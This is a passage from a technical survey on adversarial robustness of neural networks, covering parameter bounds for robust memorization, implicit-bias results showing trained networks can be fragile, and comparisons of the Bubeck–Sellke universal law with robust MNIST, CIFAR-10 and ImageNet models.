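For very small balls, robust memorization requires no more parameters than ordinary memorization. At ρ = 0.5 it requires at least 150 times as many, but the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 15,000. The lower bound hardly depends on the amount of data, because n appears only in the small second term, so it is unknown whether the number of parameters must grow in proportion to n at this ratio. When d is about as large as n or larger, Kim and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match for every ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

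Part of the gap arises because they count every entry of the weight matrices, even the zeros. Li and colleagues counted only non-zero weights and proved that about nd of them are enough for any ρ below 1/2. That is 47 million in this example, the same as for the lookup table that matches the universal law.

### Networks that are narrow but deep

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) proved in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* that, under ℓ∞ perturbations, no network design with width below d can robustly memorise every data set for every ρ below 1. Kim and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that the first layer needs at least min(n − 1, d) neurons for every ℓ∞ ratio above 1/2.

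Yu and colleagues also constructed a network that is always optimal. Let D be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between points with different labels and μ the budget. For each training point xᵢ with a positive label yᵢ, the network computes

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − (yᵢ/(D − 2μ))·(total amount by which the coordinates of x differ from those of xᵢ by more than μ).

Inside the box of permitted perturbations around xᵢ, no coordinate differs from that of xᵢ by more than μ, so Eᵢ equals yᵢ. In a box with a different label, every point exceeds this limit by at least D − 2μ in some coordinate, which makes Eᵢ zero or negative. The largest of all the Eᵢ is therefore the correct label in every box. As ρ approaches 1, D − 2μ approaches zero and the weights grow without bound.

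The network processes the training points one after another, using two layers for each, and keeps the largest value found so far. For the MNIST-sized example, it is 2,353 neurons wide and 120,001 layers deep. It has about 565 million non-zero parameters, but its weight matrices have about 660 billion entries in total.

Much narrower networks can handle smaller balls. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied widths below d. For ℓ2 balls, they proved that a network of width k can robustly memorise every data set if

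ρ ≤ (0.15/√d)·n^(−2/(k − 6)),

and that some data set defeats every network of width k, at any depth, if ρ > 4,832·n^(−2/k). With a fixed dimension and a small enough fixed ratio, the width therefore has to grow in proportion to log n. For ρ = 0.001 in the example, 20 neurons per layer are enough.

The first layer of Egosi and colleagues' network projects the data onto fewer dimensions. They proved that some projection keeps the balls around the training points apart, as well as the points themselves. Preserving the distances between the points is not enough, because a projection can stretch the balls until they overlap. The remaining layers check one training point at a time.

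A network of width W and depth H has about W²H parameters, so a narrow network can still be large if it is deep. The depth in this construction is of order n·k·log k, or about five million layers for k = 20. Multiplying by 20² gives about two billion parameters, although an unstated constant could change both numbers. Egosi and colleagues describe the parameter count as of order n when the width is constant, but in this example the width-dependent factors multiply n by more than 30,000. The table's figure of 11,000 parameters for the same ratio also leaves out logarithmic factors, so the actual construction could be much larger.

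Ordinary memorization has a similar trade-off between width and depth. According to *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026), a network of width W and depth H can memorize n points only if WH is at least about √n, up to logarithmic factors, even when the points lie on a line. At that minimum, the parameter count is about W²H = W√n, which is about √n for a narrow, deep network and about n for a wide, shallow one.

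Finding a suitable network can also be hard. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with depth 2 and width 2 can robustly memorise a given data set. The weights of their own much larger network can be computed directly from the data in polynomial time.

### New inputs can require exponentially more parameters

A network can be correct throughout every training ball and still fail on new inputs. For new inputs, Li and colleagues proved that the required number of parameters can grow exponentially with d, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. If every point of class A is at least 2ε from every point of class B, one such classifier is the sign of

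f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to A + distance to B),

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. But a network may need an enormous number of parameters to represent a function that makes the same decisions.

In the main example, the first d − 1 coordinates of an input specify a position on a grid, and each position is arbitrarily assigned to one of two classes. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can classify every input correctly using only that coordinate. But an attacker can set it to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier has to encode the class of every grid position.

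Ten positions per coordinate give 10^(d−1) positions in total. A design that can represent every pattern, even with a small constant share of errors, needs a VC dimension of about that order. Li and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound of order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) on the number of parameters, which is about 10^130 for 2ε = 0.1 and d = 784. The result also holds for other models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

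This too is a worst-case result. For some sets A and B, it holds under every distribution that gives adequate weight to every part of them, but the class pattern is arbitrary and has no regularities for a network to use. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify. Ye and colleagues' smallest pruned MNIST network reached 92% robust accuracy with fewer than 25,000 parameters.

Real images may be easier because they vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Li and colleagues cite a study that compressed MNIST images from 784 numbers to about 10. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface (a manifold) that meets certain regularity conditions, a number of parameters exponential in k·log d, rather than in d, is enough. The corresponding lower bound still grows exponentially with k.

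These formulas give little guidance at realistic sizes. For k = 10, d = 784 and 2ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 2 parameters. With ρ = 0.5, the upper bound is around 10^200 parameters if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1. The upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and an attacker who changes pixels freely can leave it.

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is much lower than robust training accuracy because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. Their theorems allow for this explanation, but a shortage of data also seems to contribute, since extra images helped more than extra parameters in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

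### When every simple classifier is fragile

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) had already described tasks that simple classifiers can solve accurately but not robustly. In the first task, the simple classifiers are linear, and the label y is +1 or −1. Each of many input coordinates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 1/2.

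Suppose there are 40,000 coordinates. When y = +1, their sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong only about three times in 100,000. Random noise of up to 1/2 per coordinate barely changes the sum, but an attacker can shift it by 20,000. A linear classifier that reads only one coordinate resists this attack, because a change of 1/2 cannot reverse the sign of ±1. However, it is wrong 49% of the time. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has an error rate of at least about 11% under attacks of this size.

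Rounding each coordinate to ±1 before adding them up removes the perturbation completely. A ReLU network can do this with two neurons per coordinate, because

ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1

equals +1 for x ≥ 1/2 and −1 for x ≤ −1/2. The robust classifier therefore needs a hidden layer of 80,000 neurons, while a single weighted sum is enough without an attacker. But with sparse connections the number of non-zero parameters grows only by a small constant factor, so the cost in width is much larger than the cost in parameters.

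In Nakkiran's second task, a robust classifier can need exponentially more computation than an ordinary one. The input contains a string of random bits z, and the label is g(z), where g is very hard to compute. One extra coordinate equals ε·g(z), so an ordinary classifier can read the label from it. An attacker with budget ε can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z. It can still recover z after a small perturbation by rounding each bit.

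If g is a random function of 40 bits, it is a table with 2^40 independent entries, so a network with 32-bit weights would typically need about 34 billion parameters to reproduce it exactly. Nakkiran calls the revealing coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature. The last coordinate in Li and colleagues' grid serves the same purpose.

In both of Nakkiran's tasks the failure affects typical inputs, but the tasks are artificial. Nakkiran acknowledges that a distribution based on such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which g is too hard only for networks of a given size. The examples prove that a lack of capacity can cause fragility, but they do not show that it does so for photographs. Fragility could also result from too little data or the difficulty of finding a robust classifier.

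A network large enough to do without fragile features can still rely on them if they are easy to learn. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers on unaltered inputs, and *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that networks trained this way tend to learn simple features rather than robust ones that are harder to fit.

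## Does a large enough network become robust when trained?

The lower bounds on capacity rule out small robust networks, but a large network is robust only if training finds robust weights. This depends on the activation function, the labels and which weights training can change. In several simple settings, ordinary training provably produces a fragile network, whatever the width, even though a robust network of the same width exists.

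### Random features and tangent kernels

Bombari and colleagues compared two models simple enough to solve exactly. Both start from a two-layer network with random weights. A random-features model keeps the first layer fixed and trains only the output weights, so with k neurons it has k trainable parameters. A neural tangent kernel model replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights and trains one coefficient per first-layer weight. With 2k neurons and d-dimensional inputs, it has p = 2kd parameters. In both models, gradient descent on the squared error leads to the exact fit closest to the starting point.

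They measured the sensitivity of the trained model f at a new input z:

S(z) = ‖z‖ · ‖gradient of f at z‖

An attacker who changes z by a small fraction δ of its length can change the output by about δ·S(z). If S(z) is 50, a 2% change can move the output by about 1, which is half the distance between the labels −1 and +1. A robust model must therefore keep S(z) bounded as the number of training points n and the dimension d grow. The sensitivity S(z) describes typical new inputs, so low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant L.

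For random features, S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. The theorem assumes noisy labels, many more neurons than training points or dimensions, and n well below d^1.5. The proof shows why extra neurons don't help. Label noise affects the slope at z through a matrix whose size is at least of order k√(n/d) divided by kn/d. The number of neurons, k, cancels, leaving √(d/n). Multiplying by the input length √d and the noise's standard deviation σ gives a sensitivity of at least order σd/√n. For 1,600 points in 1,000 dimensions, this is 25σ, ignoring constants, whether the model has a hundred thousand neurons or ten million. With ten million parameters, the universal law's expression √(nd/p) would be only 0.4.

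The theorem also requires an activation function whose average slope over Gaussian inputs is not zero. Tanh meets this condition, but x² does not, because its slopes on the two sides of zero cancel. In experiments with 400 to 1,600 points in 1,000 dimensions, as the number of neurons grew, the sensitivity levelled off with tanh but kept falling with x². The same difference appeared on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

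The tangent-kernel model can do much better. If the activation is even, meaning that ψ(−t) = ψ(t), and n is at most of order k, the sensitivity is at most of order

log k · √(nd/p).

Apart from the logarithm, this matches the universal law, so the model becomes robust once p is somewhat larger than nd. Gradient descent on the original network finds nearly the same function if the starting weights have a suitable scale, so the result also covers some real two-layer networks. But the theorem requires k, and therefore n, to be at most of order d. MNIST is far outside this range, with 77 times as many training images as pixels.

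### Margin maximisation can make a network fragile

The tangent-kernel approximation is accurate only when the weights barely move during training. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks without this restriction, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and a training method's tendency to reach particular ones is called its implicit bias.

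For the logistic loss, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every training point correctly, and only their direction settles down. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the following problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. In a linear classifier, small weights put the decision boundary far from the data, so this bias favours robustness. In a two-layer network it can have the opposite effect.

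Their example has d training points, each at distance √d from the origin along its own coordinate axis. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks fit these labels exactly, each with one neuron per training point and the point's label as the output weight:

- In the robust network, neuron i computes ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).
- In the fragile network, neuron i computes ReLU(xᵢ·x/d).

Suppose d = 784. At a training point of the robust network, all but one neuron are well below their thresholds, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 14 can change the answer. In the fragile network, all but one neuron are exactly at their thresholds. Starting from a positive point, an attacker can change the output from +1 to −1 by raising each of the 392 negative neurons by 0.005, which takes a perturbation of length only 2.83. But the fragile network is a better solution to the minimisation problem, because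 its squared weights and biases add up to 785, compared with 1,572 for the robust network.

The general theorem covers nearly orthogonal training points of length √d, with a fixed share of each label. A network with n neurons can tolerate perturbations of order √d at every training point. But if gradient flow reaches a small training loss, it converges to a network that perturbations of order √(d/n) can fool, whatever the network's width and starting weights. The same perturbation, up to its sign, works at every training point and against every network that satisfies the optimality conditions. This fits the common observations that one perturbation can fool a network on many images and that attacks often transfer between networks.

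The theorem applies only to data sets of up to about d/3 points if they are exactly orthogonal, or about √d/log d if they are random. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets of random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. With as many points as dimensions, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons had almost no effect on the size of the perturbation needed to change the predicted label. In 1,000 dimensions, the widest network had about 8 million parameters, eight times nd. The universal law allows a network of that size to fit the data smoothly, but the trained network was not smooth.

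### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended these results from the training points to new inputs, and to much larger training sets. Its data form q clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The labels are noiseless, so the universal law gives no lower bound on the number of parameters.

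One neuron per cluster is enough for a robust network. Neuron j has the weight vector 4μⱼ/d, where μⱼ is the centre of its cluster, and a bias of −2, so it responds only to its own cluster. Flipping this network's answer on a typical new input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. Gradient flow instead converges, again at any width, to a network that classifies new inputs accurately but can be fooled by perturbations of order √(d/q). Frei and colleagues point out that extra width may be necessary for robustness, as Bubeck and Sellke showed, but cannot prevent this failure.

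A simpler method can be more robust on such data. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, withstands perturbations of order √d.

The difference between √d and √(d/q) is large only when there are many clusters, and the theorem limits their number. For tight clusters with exactly orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, it allows at most 26. With 26 clusters, √(d/q) is about 20, which is larger than the robust network's guaranteed radius of √d/8, or 12.5. The theorem therefore doesn't prove a gap at this size, although it does establish how the two radii scale in very high dimensions.

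It also describes the end point of unlimited training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, found that a favourable implicit bias can take effect very slowly. They trained a network with two ReLU neurons on two points, −1 and +1, each labelled with its own value. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. If the distance is 0.1 after a thousand steps, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10^30 steps.

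The delay matters little in this example, because a boundary at 0.1 already gives 90% of the best possible margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only the two-neuron case.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what the neurons learn on clustered data. They assumed exactly orthogonal cluster centres, small starting weights and fixed output weights, and analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The weight vector of every neuron with a positive output weight converges to a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, and the other neurons do the same for the negative centres. After training, the network is close to a multiple of

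f(x) = ReLU(sum of μⱼ·x over positive clusters) − ReLU(sum of μⱼ·x over negative clusters).

On unaltered inputs this works well, because an input from any positive cluster activates the first term. But the network is sensitive to changes along all q centres at once, although each input belongs to only one cluster. Suppose there are ten clusters, five for each label, in 3,072 dimensions. If we ignore the random spread within clusters, an attacker can subtract a tenth of each positive centre from the input and add a tenth of each negative one. For an input at a positive centre, the first term falls to half its value and the second rises to the same level, so any further change in the same direction flips the answer. This perturbation has length √(d/q), or about 17.5.

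A classifier that keeps the features separate can choose the nearest centre. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so the attacker has to move half that distance, or 39.2. Averaging therefore reduces the safe distance by a factor of 2.2 with ten clusters, and would reduce it by a factor of 22 with a thousand.

The network represents only the two sums because they are enough to get the labels right. The cluster centres are orthogonal, and the network has enough neurons to give each cluster its own direction, so its lack of robustness is not caused by interference in superposition.

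More detailed labels can restore the separate features. Li and colleagues labelled each training point with its cluster, trained a network to predict the cluster, and combined the predicted probabilities into a two-class answer. They proved that each neuron then converges to a single cluster centre, and that the two-class answer withstands perturbations of order √d, the best order possible. The number of neurons is again proportional to the number of clusters, so the improvement comes from the labels rather than from extra width.

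Cluster labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. A network can predict the clusters almost perfectly even though each of its weight vectors still contains the sum of all centres with the same two-class label. Perturbations of order √(d/q) can flip this network's two-class prediction. Gradient descent with cluster labels avoids this solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

The theorems require a dimension of order q^10, which is ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. But the same pattern appeared in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and in the last layers of an image classifier for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on two-class versions of MNIST, with digits grouped into odd and even, and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes split into two groups of five. On both data sets, networks trained on the ten original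 labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on only two labels. None of these networks used adversarial training.

Changing the activation function can have a similar effect. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced ReLU with a polynomial version. Neurons then tend to align with individual cluster centres even when the labels give only the two classes. In their experiments on real data, shallow networks with this activation were much more robust than shallow ReLU networks.

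### When extra parameters make adversarial training worse

The results so far concern ordinary training. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) found that adversarial training often does not make good use of extra parameters in random-features models, even though it penalises fragile solutions directly.

Their inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a linear rule with noise:

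y = β·x + noise,

where β has length 1 and the noise has variance σ². The model has k random ReLU neurons and trains only its k output weights, so k is both the width and the number of trainable parameters. Training minimises the worst squared error within an ℓ2 distance ε of each training point. Hassani and Javanmard derived the exact robust test error, meaning the average worst squared error on new inputs, in the limit where n, d and k all grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 training points in 100 dimensions agreed closely with the formula.

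In this limit, the worst error at an input is the ordinary error plus ε times the length of the model's gradient there. Adversarial training therefore trades accuracy on the training points for a smaller gradient, so a small model that fits those points imperfectly can be more robust than a model that fits them exactly.

The effect of extra parameters depends on the size of the attack and the amount of data:

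- Without an attack, the error peaks when k = n and then falls, and the largest models are the best.
- With three training points per dimension and no label noise, attacks of size up to 0.5 make a finite k/n above 1 the best choice. Adding parameters beyond that point increases the robust error. With σ² = 0.5, the same happens for attacks of size up to 0.05.
- With attacks of size 1 or more, the robust error first rises with k, peaks at some k larger than n and then falls. But it always stays above 1 + σ², the error of a model that outputs 0 for every input.
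- With attacks of size 0.1 and 100 or more training points per dimension, the robust error can rise with k over the whole range.

The results for strong attacks provide little evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense, because these attacks change the correct answer. A perturbation of length 1 along β changes β·x by 1, which is its standard deviation, but the robust test error still compares the model's output with the original label. Under such attacks, even the true rule has a robust error of 2.63 when σ² = 0.5, while a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1.5. Weak attacks hardly change the correct answer, so the harm from extra parameters under them is better evidence.

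The setting is also unfavourable to large models because the true rule is linear and the first layer cannot learn it. In the image experiments, where training adjusted every layer, larger networks usually became more robust. These results don't contradict the universal law either, because adversarially trained networks need not fit the labels with error below the noise level.

### From smoothness to robust test error

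The bounds that More and colleagues proved for functions that fit noise imply a gap between robust test error and robust training error. For an ordinary training error of σ² − γ and perturbations of length up to ρ, the gap is at least

σ² − (√(σ² − γ) + Lρ)².

They also proved an upper limit on the gap. Apart from a small sampling term, it is at most

2C·((1 + LD)·n^(−1/d) + √(r/n)),

where D is the diameter of the input space, C depends only on d, and r limits the average squared value of the worst-case loss. This calculation considers only functions with a worst-case loss below that limit, which is why More and colleagues call it local.

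A function that fits noise has to satisfy both inequalities, which forces L to be large. Without perturbations, the resulting bound on L grows in proportion to n^(1/d). With perturbations, it levels off at

L ≥ (σ − √(σ² − γ))/ρ

when n is very large. For the labeller who errs one time in ten, σ is 0.6. If a model reduces its training error to 0.04 and ρ is 0.1, this limit is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.1 = 4. The levelling-off doesn't mean that smoother fits are possible. The earlier bound of order n^(1/d) still applies to the same functions, and it keeps growing.

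The upper limit on the gap partly answers Bubeck and Sellke's open question about robust test error. A smooth function with low robust training error also has low robust test error if there is enough data, but the amount required grows exponentially with d. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, so the limit exceeds any possible gap unless C is very small. The local term √(r/n) is at most 0.016 here and makes almost no difference.

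The number of parameters does not appear in either inequality and enters only through the universal law. Adding parameters reduces the law's lower bound on L, but in high dimensions even a smooth fit may have a large robust test error.

### When size helps

The effect of network size on robustness depends on how training uses the extra capacity. The table compares the settings covered by theorems with the image experiments.

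| Model and training | Measure of size | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, even activation, n at most about d | Parameters | Helps: the bound on sensitivity falls roughly as √(nd/p) |
| Random features, activation with a non-zero average slope, noisy labels | Trained parameters | Cannot make the model robust |
| Two-layer ReLU network, nearly orthogonal clusters, two labels | Width | Does not prevent fragility |
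| Random features, adversarial training, linear rule | Trained parameters | Can harm, especially with plenty of data |
| Deep image classifiers, adversarial training | Parameters | Usually helps, with diminishing returns |

Extra width helps little on clustered data because ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for adding features together instead of separating them. Training on cluster labels does, and adversarial training can too, since a network that adds features together has a high loss on perturbed inputs. The network then needs enough neurons to represent the features separately. This may be why size matters more in adversarial training on images than in ordinary training, but the theorems on implicit bias don't cover adversarial training, and the random-features analysis doesn't allow the first layer to learn features.

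## Do the law's numbers match the sizes of robust networks?

Bubeck and Sellke used their law to estimate how many parameters adversarially trained image classifiers need. They called the exercise highly speculative, and no theorem exactly covers these classifiers. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the law requires at least about nd parameters for a smooth fit to noisy labels. Their estimate for MNIST overlaps with the sizes that worked in practice. Their estimate for ImageNet depends so much on the inputs they chose that results from later models can't be used to confirm or refute it.

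### The MNIST comparison

In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million, far more than the number of parameters in any of these networks. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replaced the pixel count with an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, which gives a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters. They consider this estimate far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which they say gives a number on the order of 10,000.

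For 60,000 images, the classical rule gives 60,000 parameters. Training starts to work at about three times that number, which is about a fifth of the law's lower estimate. The classical rule is therefore slightly closer to this threshold, but the law is closer to the size of the largest network tested.

The jump also reflects a failure of training. Ye and colleagues' smallest pruned network had fewer than 25,000 parameters and reached 92% robust accuracy. The estimated minimum of a million parameters should apply to pruned networks too. Perhaps this one doesn't fit its labels below the noise level, or is steep only far from the data. If neither is the case, the true minimum for MNIST must be much lower than the estimate.

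### Effective dimension

Bubeck and Sellke hope the law still holds if the number of pixels is replaced by the images' effective dimension, the number of ways in which they actually vary. They prove this for data spread evenly over certain positively curved surfaces, but nobody knows whether images lie on such a surface. They cite two estimates that put MNIST's effective dimension slightly above 10, and one that puts ImageNet's at about 40.

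The scale of the variation matters as well as the number of directions. For isoperimetry, a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves like a sphere of radius 1 with dimension d/r². If the images of one kind fill a 10-dimensional region of radius 1/4, that region counts as 160-dimensional. The range of 15 to 150 for MNIST is therefore plausible, but no one has measured it.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. This gives a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small.

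The table gives nd for effective dimensions ten times apart.

| Effective dimension | MNIST (60,000 images) | ImageNet (1.28 million images) | ImageNet (14 million images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 million | 19 million | 210 million |
| 150 | 9 million | 190 million | 2.1 billion |
| 1,500 | – | 1.9 billion | 21 billion |
| 15,000 | – | 19 billion | 210 billion |

A tenfold change in the effective dimension changes the required number of parameters tenfold. For a network of fixed size, it changes the bound on the Lipschitz constant L by a factor of about 3.2. The ImageNet prediction corresponds to effective dimensions of about 700 to 7,000, far above the published estimate of 40. With a dimension of 40, 14 million images would require 560 million parameters, a size some networks had already reached.

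The number of images is also questionable. Fourteen million is roughly the size of the full ImageNet collection, but researchers usually train and test robust models on a subset with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images. Using the subset lowers the prediction to between 900 million and 9 billion parameters.

### Noise, attack size and test error

The law applies only when labels are noisy, and few MNIST labels are wrong. Bubeck and Sellke propose counting the "difficult" part of the task as noise, measured by the error rate of reasonably good ordinary models on new images, which is a couple of percent for MNIST. But a digit that these models misclassify can still have a definite correct label, and the law gives no minimum network size when labels are clean.

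Even if we accept their interpretation, such low noise reduces the number of parameters required. With labels of ±1, an error rate of 2% makes σ² about 0.08. The sharper version of the law then requires about σ²nd parameters for a smooth exact fit, or 70,000 to 700,000 for MNIST. This range includes the observed jump. However, the sharper version assumes a dimension well above 1/σ², which is about 13, so it hardly applies to an effective dimension of 15.

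The law also measures perturbations by ℓ2 length, whereas the experiments limit the change to each pixel (ℓ∞). Bubeck and Sellke believe that a variant of the law holds for ℓ∞. A rough conversion suggests that the size of the attack matters more than the choice of measure:

- On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8.4. The typical distance of an image from the average image is about 7.3. A guarantee against perturbations this large needs an L of about 1 when inputs are scaled to length 1, as the estimate of nd assumes.
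- On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a standard-sized input by this amount gives a length of 6.1, compared with a typical distance of about 90. An L of about 15 is then enough.

The required number of parameters falls with the square of L, so the ImageNet estimate would be about 200 times lower, at 50 to 500 million. Existing networks were already that large.

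The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, but Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a network with high robust accuracy on new images also has low training error and a small Lipschitz constant, which isn't necessarily true.

### Larger networks and more data on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 provides a test that depends less on the effective dimension. It has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is at most 154 million, even if the effective dimension is the full 3,072. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, which is enough for a smooth fit if the law's constants are close to 1. But according to RobustBench, its robust accuracy is only 57.14% when trained on the original images alone. The same architecture reaches 70.69% with 50 million additional synthetic images and an improved training method.

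The law's minimum network size rises with the number of training images, n. In practice, though, training a network of fixed size on more images makes it more robust, presumably because it learns the true rule better instead of memorising noise.

RobustBench also includes two studies that each trained networks of several sizes with the same number of synthetic images. The table gives the networks' approximate parameter counts and their robust accuracies in percent.

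| Network | Parameters | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 413 million | 64.58 | – |

Robust accuracy rises gradually with size, without a jump like the one on MNIST.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this trend systematically. They adversarially trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted the loss on new images, which combines errors with and without an attack, by the formula

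loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E,

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. In this formula, extra parameters reduce the loss smoothly, and nothing special happens at p = nd. Almost all of the runs used each image only once, so the networks had little opportunity to memorise label noise. The universal law therefore probably does not apply to them.

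As the computing budget increases, p and n should grow at nearly the same rate, according to the fitted formula. The universal law also links p to n, but this similarity is not evidence that robustness needs extra capacity, because researchers had already found a similar rule for ordinary language models.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71%. It has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of similar networks, and still topped RobustBench in April 2026. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a modified version of this model, but according to RobustBench, a better attack reduces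 that to 73.10%.

### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited parameters and perfectly realistic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this ceiling to attacks that change an image's correct label.

To test this, three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they showed no clear object or an object of a different class. Without the invalid images, the best model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

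The human figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from three people on one research team and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. It still suggests that part of the shortfall in robust accuracy is not due to limited network capacity.

Reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors. At the fitted growth rates, that much computation corresponds to a network with about 6 trillion parameters, some 40,000 times nd for the original CIFAR-10 images. The universal law gives the minimum size for smooth memorization, which can be far below the size needed to classify new images robustly.

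### Billion-parameter models on ImageNet

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million parameters, as the most robust ImageNet model, with 59.68% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The list shows gains from both size and training method. In one study, enlarging a ConvNeXt network from about 29 to 198 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 49.46% to 57.70%. But the smallest ConvNeXt was 14.5 points more robust than an older ResNet-50 with a similar number of parameters.

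The list leaves out a larger model from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their ViT-g, a vision transformer with 1.013 billion parameters, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under the same standard set of attacks and classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. They trained it on about 1.3 billion images from the web. To reduce the computation, they used small images and a two-step attack for most of the training, then switched to larger images and a three-step attack.

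Wang and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks during training, but the model also reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. The mismatch between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is therefore unlikely to explain why a model so much smaller than the law predicts did so well.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effects of model size and data on smaller vision transformers, using a 20-step attack. With the 1.28 million images of the standard subset, robust accuracy was 52.5% for ViT-B, 54.7% for ViT-L and 54.9% for ViT-H. These designs normally have about 87, 300 and 630 million parameters, although Wang and colleagues list ViT-H at 304 million. Adding a collection of about 13 million images raised ViT-L to 56.1% with the same amount of training and 58.3% with longer training. With the larger collection and longer training, ViT-H reached 60.5%, which was 2.2 points above ViT-L, compared with 0.2 points on the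 standard subset. With the 1.3 billion web images and still longer training, ViT-H reached 68.2%.

Most of the improvement came from more data and longer training, but larger networks benefited more from both. Moving from ViT-H to ViT-g added another 1.2 points under the standard attacks.

Whether these results refute Bubeck and Sellke's prediction depends on what counts as a good robust model, which they did not define. If 71% accuracy under attack is good enough, a network with a tenth to a hundredth of the predicted number of parameters has reached it. If a good model must be as accurate under attack as on unaltered images, none exists yet, and the prediction could still be right.

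The ViT-g result doesn't contradict the theorem itself. The network has fewer parameters than training images and saw each image only about four times, so it probably did not memorise the noise in its training data.

The ImageNet prediction is too imprecise to test. Plausible choices of effective dimension, number of images and attack size put the minimum anywhere from below 100 million to 100 billion parameters, and the amount of noise adds further uncertainty. But enlarging the network helped very little without more data, so the suggestion that size alone limited robust ImageNet models now looks wrong.

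### Language models

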